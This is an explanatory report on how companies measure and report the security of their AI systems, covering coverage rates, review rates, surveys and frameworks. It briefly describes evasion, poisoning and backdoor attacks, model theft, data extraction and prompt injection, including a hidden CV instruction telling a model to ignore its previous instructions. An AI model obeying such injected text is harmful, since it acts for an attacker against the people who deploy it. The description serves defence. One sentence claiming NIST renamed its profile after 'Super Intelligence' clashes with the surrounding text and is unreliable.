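# Security metrics for AI systems in corporate risk reporting

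## What is a security metric for an AI system?

A security metric for an AI system is a number that a company calculates by a stated rule and uses to judge how well it protects that system. Companies that build, buy or use AI produce many such metrics and report a few of them to directors, investors and regulators. Three examples cover different stages of a system's life. Adversarial-training coverage is the share of a company's models that have been trained on deliberately misleading inputs to help them resist similar ones later. The review rate is the share of AI systems that had a completed security assessment before they went into use. Response time is how long the company takes to contain an incident after discovering it.

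None of the three means much until the company states what it counts as a system, an attack or an incident. Each is harder to define for AI than for ordinary software.

### The system around the model

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a forecast, a label or a paragraph of text. Developers train it with a procedure that adjusts its internal parameters until its outputs fit example data, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An AI system is the model together with the software, data, tools and permissions that a company deploys with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts the processes for training, testing and deploying the model as components of the system. It divides AI into predictive systems, which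 classify or forecast, and generative systems, which produce text, images or code. Large language models (LLMs), which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, are generative.

A customer-service chatbot includes much more than a model. The company writes a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions on the chatbot's purpose and behaviour. Other software finds relevant pages in internal documents and adds them to the model's input. The chatbot may also have tools, and permissions to use them, for tasks such as looking up orders or issuing refunds. The system is an agent if the model chooses a step, uses a tool and reads the result before choosing the next step. There is good reason to count systems and not just models, because two companies can rent the same model and run very different risks. One may use it to summarise press releases, while the other lets it read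 customers' mail and move money.

The number of AI systems a company counts depends on how it defines "AI". Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, deliberately leave the term undefined, and their examples include search engines, recommendation systems and scheduling software as well as LLMs and agents. A company that follows their list will count far more systems than one that counts only chatbots, so every percentage it calculates over its systems will differ too. NIST now calls theagency's profile the *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). According to its project page, NIST held working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026 and is reviewing public comments on the draft.

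### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, an attacker gives a trained model a misleading input, called an adversarial example. The change to the input can be too small for a person to notice and still alter the model's answer. Vassilev and colleagues mention vision models that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs. In an example more relevant to companies, an attacker can modify malware until a detection model classifies it as legitimate.

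Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants corrupt examples in the data so that the model learns a wrong association or a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour whenever a certain word or pattern appears. Developers of large models collect much of their data from the web, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains that a public dataset links to and replace the pages. Attackers can also publish a ready-made model with a backdoor. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive further training by the company that adopts the model.

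An attacker can steal a model without a break-in by sending it chosen queries, recording the answers and training a near-copy on them, as Breier, Baldwin and colleagues describe in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020). In data extraction, the attacker questions a model until it reproduces personal or confidential material from its training data or from documents that the surrounding software has supplied. Vassilev and colleagues report that, for certain models, this exposes details such as email addresses at rates above 8 percent, though the models may attach an address to the wrong person.

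Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text directly or hide it in something the system will read later. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks an LLM to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. David C points out that the possible damage grows with the system's tools, and in the worst case equals what an attacker could do with direct access to them.

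AI systems are also open to older kinds of attack, such as a stolen password or a break-in through an unpatched server. Vassilev and colleagues leave these to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. A company that reports "AI incidents" has to decide whether to include them, so two companies with identical histories can publish different totals.

### How AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws

Ordinary software follows a programmer's instructions and normally produces the same result from the same input, but an LLM may refuse the same malicious request nine times and comply on the tenth. One passed test therefore proves little, so testers report a rate where they might once have reported a pass or a fail. Breier and colleagues add that exhaustive testing is hard or impossible because a model accepts such large and varied inputs and responds to them in such complex ways. They write that the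 probability of a correct result may be very high but never reaches 1.

Weaknesses in AI systems can also be harder to repair than those in ordinary software. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating the typed text as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because an LLM has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reports that researchers have studied misleading images for over a decade with little progress on robustness, whereas small code changes often fix an ordinary vulnerability. Megas and colleagues note that some weaknesses are inherent in the model or its training data. Removing one of these may mean retraining the model, and if that fails or costs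 too much, the company can only replace the model or restrict what it may do.

Existing defences come without guarantees. Modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues find no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack may defeat it. A company can then keep reporting that 90 percent of its models have the defence in place, even though it no longer protects them.

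The contrast between AI flaws and conventional ones can be overstated. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* acknowledges that conventional cybersecurity also has some long-lived, unpatchable flaws, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, leaves open whether AI vulnerabilities are a distinct class at all. But even a difference of degree matters for measurement, because a company that enters AI flaws in its usual vulnerability statistics, with a deadline for closing each one, will accumulate entries that nobody can close.

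Many companies build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from an outside developer, and typically cannot inspect its training data or retrain it from scratch. They may also have no formal way to report a problem. In the study of 264 vendors, 36 percent had no channel for disclosing vulnerabilities. Gupta and Galinkin (2020), in *Green Lighting ML*, had already described a similar gap between the people who build a model and the engineers who deploy it, who often do not know its details or likely weaknesses. They called for a method of scoring model risk, which they said would need standard definitions across the field.

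### Numerator, denominator and time window

AI security reporting can borrow terms from general security measurement. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) distinguishes a measure from a metric. A measure is an objective numerical value obtained by measurement. A metric uses measures or other assessment results to track progress and support decisions against a set target. The guide's example of a measure is that 98 percent of authorised accounts belong to current employees, a number that means the same thing wherever it appears. "Maturity level 3" is not a measure, because the 3 stands for a set of qualities and has no meaning outside its scale. A red square on a risk chart is not a measure either.

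Many of the figures that companies report are ratios. The numerator is the number of cases that meet a condition, the denominator is the number of cases the company considered, and the time window is the date or period for which it counted both. For a coverage rate, which is the share of systems to which a company has applied a control, the rule is:

coverage rate = systems with the control ÷ systems in scope × 100

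Schroeder and colleagues advise organisations to write down the scope, formula, target, data source and date of every measure, and how often they collect the data. They also recommend that, where possible, the person who collects the data should not be the person who owns it, to avoid a conflict of interest.

The choice of denominator can change a metric's value. Suppose a scan finds 240 AI systems at a company, and 160 of them are in its AI inventory, the list of AI systems that it builds, buys or uses. Of the listed systems, 100 run on suppliers' models and 60 on the company's own. The inventory covers 160 ÷ 240, or 67 percent, of the systems found. Some of the 80 missing systems may be shadow AI, meaning AI that employees use without the company's approval or knowledge. Others may be approved systems that nobody listed.

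Suppose a director asks how much of the company's AI depends on suppliers. Of the 160 systems in the inventory, 100 use a supplier's model, or 62.5 percent. The scan also found 80 unlisted systems, and the company does not know what they run on. The share of all 240 systems could therefore be anywhere from 42 percent (100 ÷ 240), if none of the 80 uses a supplier's model, to 75 percent (180 ÷ 240), if all of them do. The scan may also have missed some systems.

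The date also matters. If employees started using 30 more systems next month without listing them, inventory coverage would fall from 67 to 59 percent, even though nobody had removed an entry.

### Four kinds of figure

Security figures for AI fall roughly into four kinds, which answer different questions even when they appear side by side on the same page.

| Kind | Example | Numerator | Denominator | Time window |
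|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of activity | Red-team exercises held | Exercises completed (a plain count) | None | A quarter |
| Coverage rate | Inventory coverage | Systems in the inventory | Systems found by a scan | The date of the scan |
| Test result | Attack success rate | Attack goals judged achieved | Attack goals attempted | One test of one version |
| Outcome metric | Incidents per system | Incidents discovered | Systems in use | A year |

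Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or having others do so, to find its weaknesses. The number of exercises, like any count of activity, is hard to interpret alone because twelve in a quarter may be plenty for a company with fifteen systems and very few for one with 240. A coverage rate solves this problem by adding a denominator, but it measures only how widely the company has applied a control. Testing can show whether the control works, but the result depends on which attacks the tester chooses. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff, where a badly designed test can produce a better score but less information.

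Outcome metrics record what happened, such as incidents and losses. Successful test attacks are outcomes too, but of an event that the tester staged. Outcome metrics come closest to what a company wants to know, but they are easy to misread, since a low incident count can mean strong defences, few attackers or poor detection. Schroeder and colleagues consider incident data suspect when only a few parts of an organisation report to the database.

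The guide classifies measures slightly differently. Implementation measures track the progress of controls and correspond to coverage rates. Effectiveness measures track how well controls work, and efficiency measures track how promptly they work. Impact measures track how security affects the organisation, including costs, savings, fines and public trust. Response time is an efficiency measure in this scheme, but it is also an outcome metric because it records real events. The guide separately distinguishes leading indicators, which track events or behaviour that precede incidents, from lagging indicators, which track results.

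Only a metric's formula shows what kind of measure it is, because a single heading can cover several kinds. For example, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which proposes a way to govern the digital identities of AI systems, includes under "behavioral" metrics a count of unusual events, the average time to investigate them and the percentage traced to known attackers.

ISACA's *The Security Metrics That Lie* (2026) argues that companies should report less on their activity and more on their exposure, and proposes that boards ask what percentage of AI usage is visible. The invented company might answer "67 percent", but that figure is a share of systems, and the scan did not measure use. One unlisted chatbot that a thousand employees use every day could account for more use than dozens of listed systems.

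### Who reads the figures

Engineers have to fix a particular system, so they need detail about it, such as which injection attempts succeeded against the latest version. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs a company's security, compares systems and decides where to put people and money. Schroeder and colleagues suggest figures for these decisions, such as the number of incidents in a year or the cost per incident. The board of directors, often through an audit or risk committee, oversees the CISO's work and sees far fewer numbers.

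Outside the company, investors want to know whether a security failure could reduce its value, and they rely largely on what the company chooses or has to publish. Regulators check whether the company meets its legal duties. Insurers decide whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions.

A figure usually loses detail between the engineers and these readers, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that a measure without context can lead to indecision or unintended consequences. They suggest reporting the risk the measure indicates, whether that risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and what decision may follow. At the invented company, a director could do little with "inventory coverage is 67 percent". It would be more useful to report that 80 systems are missing from the inventory, that nobody has checked what data they can reach, and that the board must decide whether they may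 keep running in the meantime.

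## Which security measures do companies track for their AI?

There is little direct evidence on which AI security metrics companies calculate. Researchers have mostly asked companies which attacks they fear and which controls they have. The answers about controls help show what companies can measure, since a company cannot count attacks without logs or report test results without running tests. The research suggests that most companies secure AI with the tools they already used for ordinary software, and probably rely on the figures those tools produce.

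### Studies from 2020 to 2023

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem, even though the team had left out start-ups and chosen organisations with fairly mature machine learning. Ten named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and two named adversarial examples, which adversarial training is meant to resist.

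Kumar and colleagues give two versions of their study's best-known finding. In their introduction, they write that 25 of the 28 organisations (89 percent) lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. In their results, the figure is 22 of 25 (88 percent), because they exclude three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. Including those three in the total would lower it to 79 percent. The accompanying table also uses a different question, whether the organisation secures its machine learning today, and a company could answer yes while still lacking the right tools.

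Kumar and colleagues found that security analysts had almost no visibility into machine-learning systems. They recommended that developers log important events and send the logs to the monitoring software that analysts already use.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists, using 32 questions. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and online communities, and only about a third of respondents claimed any knowledge of security. Some had experienced evasion or poisoning attacks, but respondents worried more about ordinary threats such as faulty access control. An organisation's size, sector and years of using machine learning did not predict its exposure to attacks. Its number of defences did depend on its exposure, or on how likely respondents thought an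 attack was, so a long list of defences may reflect past attacks as much as foresight. Respondents also confused failures caused by attackers with accidental ones. Staff who make the same mistake when logging incidents will inflate the count of attacks.

*MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) proposes a prototype maturity model that companies can use to grade themselves on 19 security practices across the stages of machine-learning development. Each practice has three levels. In "model hardening", a company reaches level 1 if it uses adversarial training occasionally, without a fixed procedure, level 2 if hardening is standard for every model, and level 3 if hardening is part of the training process by design. The levels grade how formal a practice is, so a level 3 company could still have models that are easy to fool. The levels are also ranks, for which Schroeder and colleagues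 recommend medians and percentiles. An average would treat the step from level 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. Jedrzejewski and colleagues had not yet tested the maturity model with companies.

### What companies protect in 2026

The more recent AI Security Decisions Report (September 2026) draws on a survey run by Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, and Sounil Yu. Zeltser's *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* invited anyone whose job includes securing AI to answer ten questions anonymously, and SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) publicised the survey. More than 300 people replied. They were volunteers, and several could have described the same company without anyone knowing.

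Zeltser (2026) writes in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came next, followed by controls the company had built itself and, last, products made specifically for AI security.

The survey also asked which assets had at least one dedicated control, meaning one set up for that asset in particular. Three assets that make agents work were the least likely to have one:

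- the orchestration layer, which connects the model to its tools and data
- runtime data, such as prompts, retrieved documents and the agent's memory
- the agent's identity, meaning the credentials with which it acts

Respondents named runtime data and agent identities most often as their greatest worry. A company that calculates control coverage only over its models and training data would leave out both. AI-generated code was the most widespread asset, but almost nobody named it as a worry, even though fewer than half of the organisations that had it gave it a dedicated control. A general tool may still protect an asset that has no dedicated control.

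The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said accountability was shared with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not settled it. People in this last group were about twice as likely as those whose CISO was accountable to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser infers that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. However, the group contains only about forty people, and some of their employers may have too little AI to need an owner or a control.

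### Why vendor surveys are weaker evidence

Many of the other figures come from companies that sell security products, and these companies can benefit when a survey finds a gap that their products fill. They also choose whom to ask and how to word the questions, and often publish little about either. The technical report for the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) lists further weaknesses of rival surveys, including small UK samples, online-only data collection and the omission of small organisations.

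Results vary widely on whether companies have rules for AI. *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, by the research and advisory firm IANS, uses data from 113 CISOs in the first half of 2026. The training company SANS Institute (2026) surveyed 536 people in cybersecurity and IT. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* covers a survey published by the security vendor Check Point. The official British figure comes from a representative sample of UK organisations in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the science and technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office.

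| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS | 113 CISOs | A dedicated AI policy | 66% |
| SANS Institute | Security leaders, from a sample of 536 | A formal AI risk programme | 50% |
| SANS Institute | Practitioners, from the same sample | A formal AI risk programme | 36% |
| TechInformed, on Check Point | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Written AI security policies | 45% |
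| TechInformed, on Check Point | The same people | Policies that the company enforces and audits | 14% |
| DSIT and the Home Office | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Cybersecurity practices for AI risks | 24% |

The two groups in the SANS survey answered the same question, but their results differ by 14 points. Half of the leaders believed that a formal programme existed, but SANS Institute points out that people on the team should be able to point to a programme and describe it. The British figure is the lowest of those that measure only whether firms have rules, partly because most UK businesses are tiny and the question included firms that were only considering AI. The firms asked made up 31 percent of businesses, so about 7 percent of all UK businesses (0.31 × 0.24) were in this group and had such practices.

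The cloud-security company Wiz found that 13 percent of organisations used tools that check the security settings of AI systems, according to THE Journal's *AI Security Controls Lag Behind Adoption of AI Cloud Services* (2025). Pentera surveyed 300 US security leaders for its *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026). According to BriefGlance's *AI Security Gaps Widen as Adoption Outpaces Controls, Pentera Survey Finds*, 11 percent used AI-specific tools and 75 percent relied on older controls. The questions differed, so the 13 and 11 percent figures do not show a decline. Both fit Zeltser's finding that AI-specific products come last, which makes the vendor surveys more convincing because Zeltser has less to sell.

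### Five families of measures

The measures a company could track for its AI fall into five broad groups. No standard sets the formulas, so each formula below is one reasonable version.

| Family | Example formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory completeness | Systems in the inventory ÷ systems found by any search × 100 | Systems that no search found |
| Control coverage | Required controls in place ÷ controls required × 100 | Controls that do not work |
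| Test findings and repair | Findings fixed and retested ÷ findings due for repair in the period × 100 | Flaws that the tests did not reach |
| Agent identities and permissions | Permissions used in the past 90 days ÷ permissions granted × 100 | Harmful use of a permission the agent needs |
| Incidents | Confirmed AI incidents in a year ÷ average number of systems in use | Incidents that nobody noticed |

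Inventory completeness is hard to measure because a company has to estimate how many AI systems it has in total. The invented company in the previous section scanned its networks and found 240 AI systems, 160 of them in its inventory. It could use expense records to estimate how many the scan missed. Suppose those records show payments for 60 AI systems, and the scan found 40 of them. If the scan found the same two-thirds of all systems, the company has about 240 ÷ (40 ÷ 60) = 360, and its inventory covers 44 percent of them rather than 67 percent. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next. The method assumes that the scan is as likely to find systems in the expense records as other systems. Free tools on employees' own phones are probably harder to find, so the true total may be higher than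 360.

Companies also need to measure how much shadow AI is used, beyond counting systems. If a company's logs show 9,000 sessions a week in approved AI tools and its web traffic shows another 3,000 in unapproved ones, the approved share of observed use is 75 percent. The visible share of all use is harder to calculate, because the total includes sessions that the company cannot see. An anonymous staff survey could give a rough estimate. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that security teams surveyed by the publisher O'Reilly worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing, which gives them reason to want such an estimate. In the Wiz survey, 35 percent of organisations ran audits to identify shadow AI.

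To calculate control coverage, a company first needs a list of the controls it should have. Zeltser and Yu, in *The AI Defense Matrix*, offer a grid with a row for each of eight kinds of AI asset and a column for each of six security functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company could measure coverage as the share of applicable cells that have a control. If 40 cells apply and 30 have a control, coverage is 75 percent. This measure gives every cell equal weight, though a missing control on an agent's credentials may matter far more than a missing recovery plan for a test server.

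Repair rates depend on which findings are counted. Orca Security, a vendor, analysed data from its own platform at more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026, which let it observe systems directly instead of relying on what people reported. It found that 99.9 percent of AI vulnerability alerts with an available fix remained unpatched. The meaning of that figure depends on whether repaired alerts stay in the data. If they drop out, nearly all the remaining alerts will be unpatched however quickly companies work. A company can avoid this problem by taking all the findings that fell due in a quarter and counting how many it had fixed and retested by the deadline.

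A company can count its AI agents' identities, check that each has a named owner, and compare the permissions granted with those used. If an agent has 40 permissions and used 12 of them in the past 90 days, the other 28 are mainly useful to an attacker, except any the agent needs only at year-end. Companies can also measure oversight. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 percent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and 49 percent can audit every agent action. If both figures describe the same organisations, between 21 and 51 percent let agents act without sign-off and cannot audit everything they do. The security vendor Netskope (2026) surveyed 1,253 cybersecurity professionals and found that 91 percent learn what an agent did only afterwards.

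Incident counts depend above all on how "incident" is defined. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Survey Finds Widespread AI Governance and Data Security Gaps* (2026) reports that 80 percent of organisations had at least one "security or AI-related incident" in the past year. An ordinary phishing attack could qualify, so the figure does not show how many organisations had an incident involving AI.

### What the frameworks ask companies to measure

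Official frameworks mostly give companies instructions for choosing their own metrics instead of a list to adopt. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The "measure" function calls for companies to select metrics for their most significant AI risks, document the risks they cannot or will not measure, and evaluate each system's security and resilience. The "govern" function calls for a way to inventory AI systems. The framework does not include a formula for inventory completeness or a passing score for security.

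NIST's general measurement guide covers method in more detail. Schroeder and colleagues devote one volume to selecting measures and another to building a measurement programme. They warn that a single measure may not provide enough data for a decision, but accept that no organisation has the resources to collect every possible measure. Each organisation has to find the number of measures and depth of analysis that suit it.

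ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and companies can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet it. It requires each company to decide what to monitor and measure, how to do it, and when to collect and evaluate the results, so two certified companies can have no security metric in common. The company must also keep evidence of the results, carry out internal audits and have its top management review its system for managing AI. A company with poor figures can still be certified, because the certificate confirms that it has a working process for measurement.

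It makes sense for companies to choose their own security measures, because a bank's fraud detector and a retailer's chatbot face different attacks. But this means outsiders can rarely compare the results.

### New metrics or the standard ones?

Security specialists disagree about whether AI needs its own metrics. Writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, Ali Nouman argues that it does. He says the usual figures, such as vulnerabilities closed and mean time to respond, assume a stable set of assets and human attackers. AI breaks both assumptions because employees adopt tools unnoticed and attackers automate their work. Nouman writes that few organisations report how complete their AI inventory is, how fast their non-human identities are growing, or whether they can trace an automated decision. He says metrics must predict the probability of a breach, but offers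 no data showing that his proposed metrics do.

Bernard Brantley, CISO of the network-security company Corelight, takes the opposite view. "I don't think that they should differ from your standard metrics," he says in CSO Online's *Boards don’t need cyber metrics — they need risk signals* (2026). He thinks AI increases the scale and speed of familiar problems, such as intruders getting in, moving between systems and taking data out. He also mentions that an AI agent cut repair times by 60 percent in one part of his team's work, but this is an example of using AI for defence and has little bearing on how to measure an AI system's security.

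Richard Bejtlich, a strategist at the same company, takes a position between the two. He considers the time taken to detect and contain an intrusion "the whole game", but told CSO Online that companies must first find out where and how widely they use AI. Wendy Nather, a former CISO, adds that board reports should include some things that nobody can count, such as a near miss or a change in the assumptions behind the security programme.

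The two positions are closer than they seem. Most of what Nouman asks for applies existing measures to new objects, since security teams already counted computers and user accounts before they had AI agents. Brantley's position works well when an attacker steals an agent's password and moves through the network, because the standard detection and containment times still apply. It works less well when a customer persuades a chatbot to give an undeserved refund. The chatbot uses a permission that the company gave it, so there may be no break-in to detect and no software patch to install. The company needs to know how often such attempts succeed and how much money the chatbot can pay out without approval, which patch rates and response times don't measure.

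## How is the share of AI systems reviewed before deployment worked out?

Before a company lets customers use a refund chatbot, it can check how easily someone could talk the chatbot into a payment and how large a payment it could make. Such checks belong in a pre-deployment security review, and the review rate is the coverage rate for this control:

review rate = systems with a completed review before deployment ÷ systems in scope × 100

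### A worked example

The invented company from the earlier sections reviewed 128 AI systems before launch, all of which are in its inventory of 160. Its scan found 240 systems in total. Since launch, 80 of the 128 have changed materially, for example because a team connected new tools or switched to another model, and nobody has reviewed them again. The reviews of the other 48 are still current.

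| Question | Calculation | Review rate |
|---|---|---|
| What share of listed systems had a review before launch? | 128 ÷ 160 | 80% |
| What share of all systems found had a review before launch? | 128 ÷ 240 | 53% |
| What share of all systems found has a review that is still current? | 48 ÷ 240 | 20% |

All three rates are correct, but a director who hears "80 percent" could reasonably assume that reviewers have checked four in five of the company's AI systems as they now run, when they have checked only one in five. If the company has about 360 systems, as its expense records suggested, only 13 percent have a current review.

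The drop from 80 to 53 percent comes from systems missing from the inventory, which need an owner and a first review. The drop from 53 to 20 percent comes from systems that changed after launch, which need a repeat review. A company that publishes only one of the rates can't show which problem is larger.

These rates cover all systems in use on one date. A company can also calculate the rate for recent launches, which shows whether staff are following the review rule now. Suppose 30 of the 160 listed systems launched last quarter and 15 of them had a review. The rate for new launches is 50 percent, compared with 87 percent (113 ÷ 130) for older systems. A board that saw only the overall rate of 80 percent would miss this decline.

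### The definitions behind the rate

If ten departments use the same AI assistant, the company has to decide whether to count one system or ten. Most US federal agencies face the same problem every year, when they have to publish an inventory of their AI for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to count "use cases", or specific scenarios in which they use AI. For common commercial uses, such as drafting documents or generating code, an agency can make a single entry no matter how many offices use them.

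Each system counted in the share should match what the security reviewers examined. If they approved an AI assistant in general, and one department later connects it to payroll records while another puts it on a public website, the review covers neither use.

Exemptions can also raise the rate. If the invented company exempted 20 of its 32 unreviewed listed systems as low-risk and dropped them from the denominator, its rate would rise from 80 to 91 percent (128 ÷ 140) with no more reviews. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a required safeguard for a particular use, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and the reason for it. A company could do something similar by keeping exempt systems in the denominator and reporting how many there are.

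A review can be a ten-minute questionnaire or several weeks of attempted attacks. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software then assigns requirements based on the release's risk. This is sensible, since a tool that summarises meetings needs less scrutiny than an agent that can send money. But a review rate counts both reviews equally, so a company should at least state the minimum that a review must contain. It should also not count any review that finished after launch or left a serious finding open.

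Some reviews have little to do with security. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the testing that federal agencies must do before deployment simulates expected real-world outcomes. A model that helps diagnose patients could pass such a test on accuracy and still follow instructions that an attacker hid in a medical record.

Many products reach users in stages, so the share can depend on which release counts as deployment. Microsoft released Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, through its limited Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. If a company finished reviewing a product like this in May, the review would count as pre-deployment only under the June date.

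OMB classifies AI use cases as in development or acquisition, in pilot, deployed or retired, and requires answers about testing only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. A company that copied this rule could keep a system in "pilot" for a year without having to count it. A pilot that handles real customer data can leak it, so the date when a system first serves real users or handles real data is a safer cut-off.

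An AI system can change without anyone at the company editing its code. The supplier may update the model, or an employee may edit the system prompt or give an agent another permission. The company can't repeat a full review after every small edit, so it needs a list of material changes that trigger one. Reasonable triggers include a new model version, a new tool or permission, a new source of outside text and a new group of users.

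A narrow list of material changes raises the reported rate. If only 30 of the 80 changed systems had switched models, and the company counted no other change as material, it could treat 98 reviews as current instead of 48. The rate in the last row of the table would then rise from 20 to 41 percent.

### How many organisations have a review process?

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that 64 percent of organisations assess the security of their AI tools, up from 37 percent a year earlier. The Forum asked whether an organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", and respondents could answer yes or no. The figure is therefore the share of organisations with such a process and doesn't show how many systems go through it.

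The invented company would say it has a review process whether its review rate was 80, 53 or 20 percent. If one company reviews all 10 of its AI systems and another has 200 systems and no review process, half of the companies have a process, but fewer than 5 percent of their combined systems (10 ÷ 210) were reviewed.

The 64 percent consists of 40 percent that review their AI tools periodically and 24 percent that assess them only once. The Forum describes both kinds of review as taking place before deployment, so it is unclear whether the periodic group checks a system again once it is in use. If it does, it may be better able to catch changes after launch.

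The World Economic Forum collected 873 responses between 25 August and 1 October 2025 and kept 804 from 92 countries after checking respondents' qualifications. The respondents included 316 CISOs, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives, along with academics and people from civil society and the public sector. The sample was large, but the Forum does not describe selecting it at random. It thanks bodies such as the Cloud Security Alliance and the Cyber Threat Alliance for contributing to the survey, and organisations in such networks probably take more interest in security than most. The official British survey, which used a representative sample, found cybersecurity practices for AI at only 24 percent of the businesses surveyed. Its question was different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Forum's 64 percent would not hold for businesses in general.

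The rise from 37 to 64 percent should also be read with care, because the Forum did not survey the same organisations each year. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) drew on 321 qualified participants, compared with 804 in the later survey. A change in who answered could account for part of the increase, though probably not all of it. If 321 of the later respondents resembled the earlier ones and still had a rate of 37 percent, the other 483 would need a rate of about 82 percent to bring the total to 64 percent. It seems likely that more organisations did adopt a process, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

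### What Microsoft and Google publish

Large AI developers publish counts of their reviews. Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI from July 2025 to June 2026, about 30 percent of them for agentic systems. Its report variously describes the items reviewed as features or products, releases, and cases that employees submitted for guidance. These are different units, since one product can have several releases and a team can submit a case without launching anything.

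Over the same twelve months, Microsoft carried out more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, meaning those that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30 percent involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 percent were custom systems for particular customers. Microsoft has processed over 1,900 such submissions since 2019, so almost a quarter of them came in the latest year. That could mean its teams are building more high-risk AI or have become better at reporting it.

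Microsoft also reports that its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) counts over 350 exercises in 2025 by its Content Adversarial Red Team. These counts don't measure the quality of the tests, and they don't show which company tested more, because neither company defines how much work an operation or an exercise involves. Google's team also concentrates on risks such as harmful content and child safety, while Microsoft's tests new, high-impact technologies more broadly.

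Neither company gives a total number of launches to compare its counts with, so outsiders cannot calculate a review rate. Google writes that its AI launches undergo expert review, with one forum approving new models and others handling applications. Read literally, this means that 100 percent of launches are reviewed, but Google gives no count of launches or exceptions to support it.

Microsoft also does not report how many products its reviewers stopped, delayed or changed, though it forbids certain restricted uses and can require extra safeguards for sensitive ones. A rejection rate alone would be hard to interpret, because a low one can mean that reviewers approve everything or that teams fix problems before they apply. A company could address this by also counting the reviews that led to a change in the product.

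Microsoft describes a few such changes. Its staff tested MAI-Image-1, an image-generating model, without safety filters and found that it could produce some harmful images. They then switched on the filters, added more detectors for the borderline cases that remained, and made the system stricter about images of children, even though this would block some harmless requests. This is good evidence that the assessment affected the product, but Microsoft chose which cases to publish. In its account of Copilot Cowork, Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to prompt injection and other risks without giving any rates.

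Microsoft also says its Security Response Center received over 11,000 problem reports in 2025, of which more than 600, or about 5 percent, became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28 percent of reported cases as "not a vulnerability" and warns that its breakdown is only a rough guide. It does not link the cases to earlier reviews, so the figures can't show how often reviewers missed something.

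### System-by-system data from US agencies

US federal agencies come closer than companies to publishing a true review rate, because their inventories list each AI use case separately. In a 2025 memorandum, OMB directed agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. The inventory form has questions on pre-deployment testing, independent review, and "authorization to operate", the formal security approval that federal information systems need. The authorization is probably the closest of the three to a security review, though an AI feature may be covered by the approval of a larger system.

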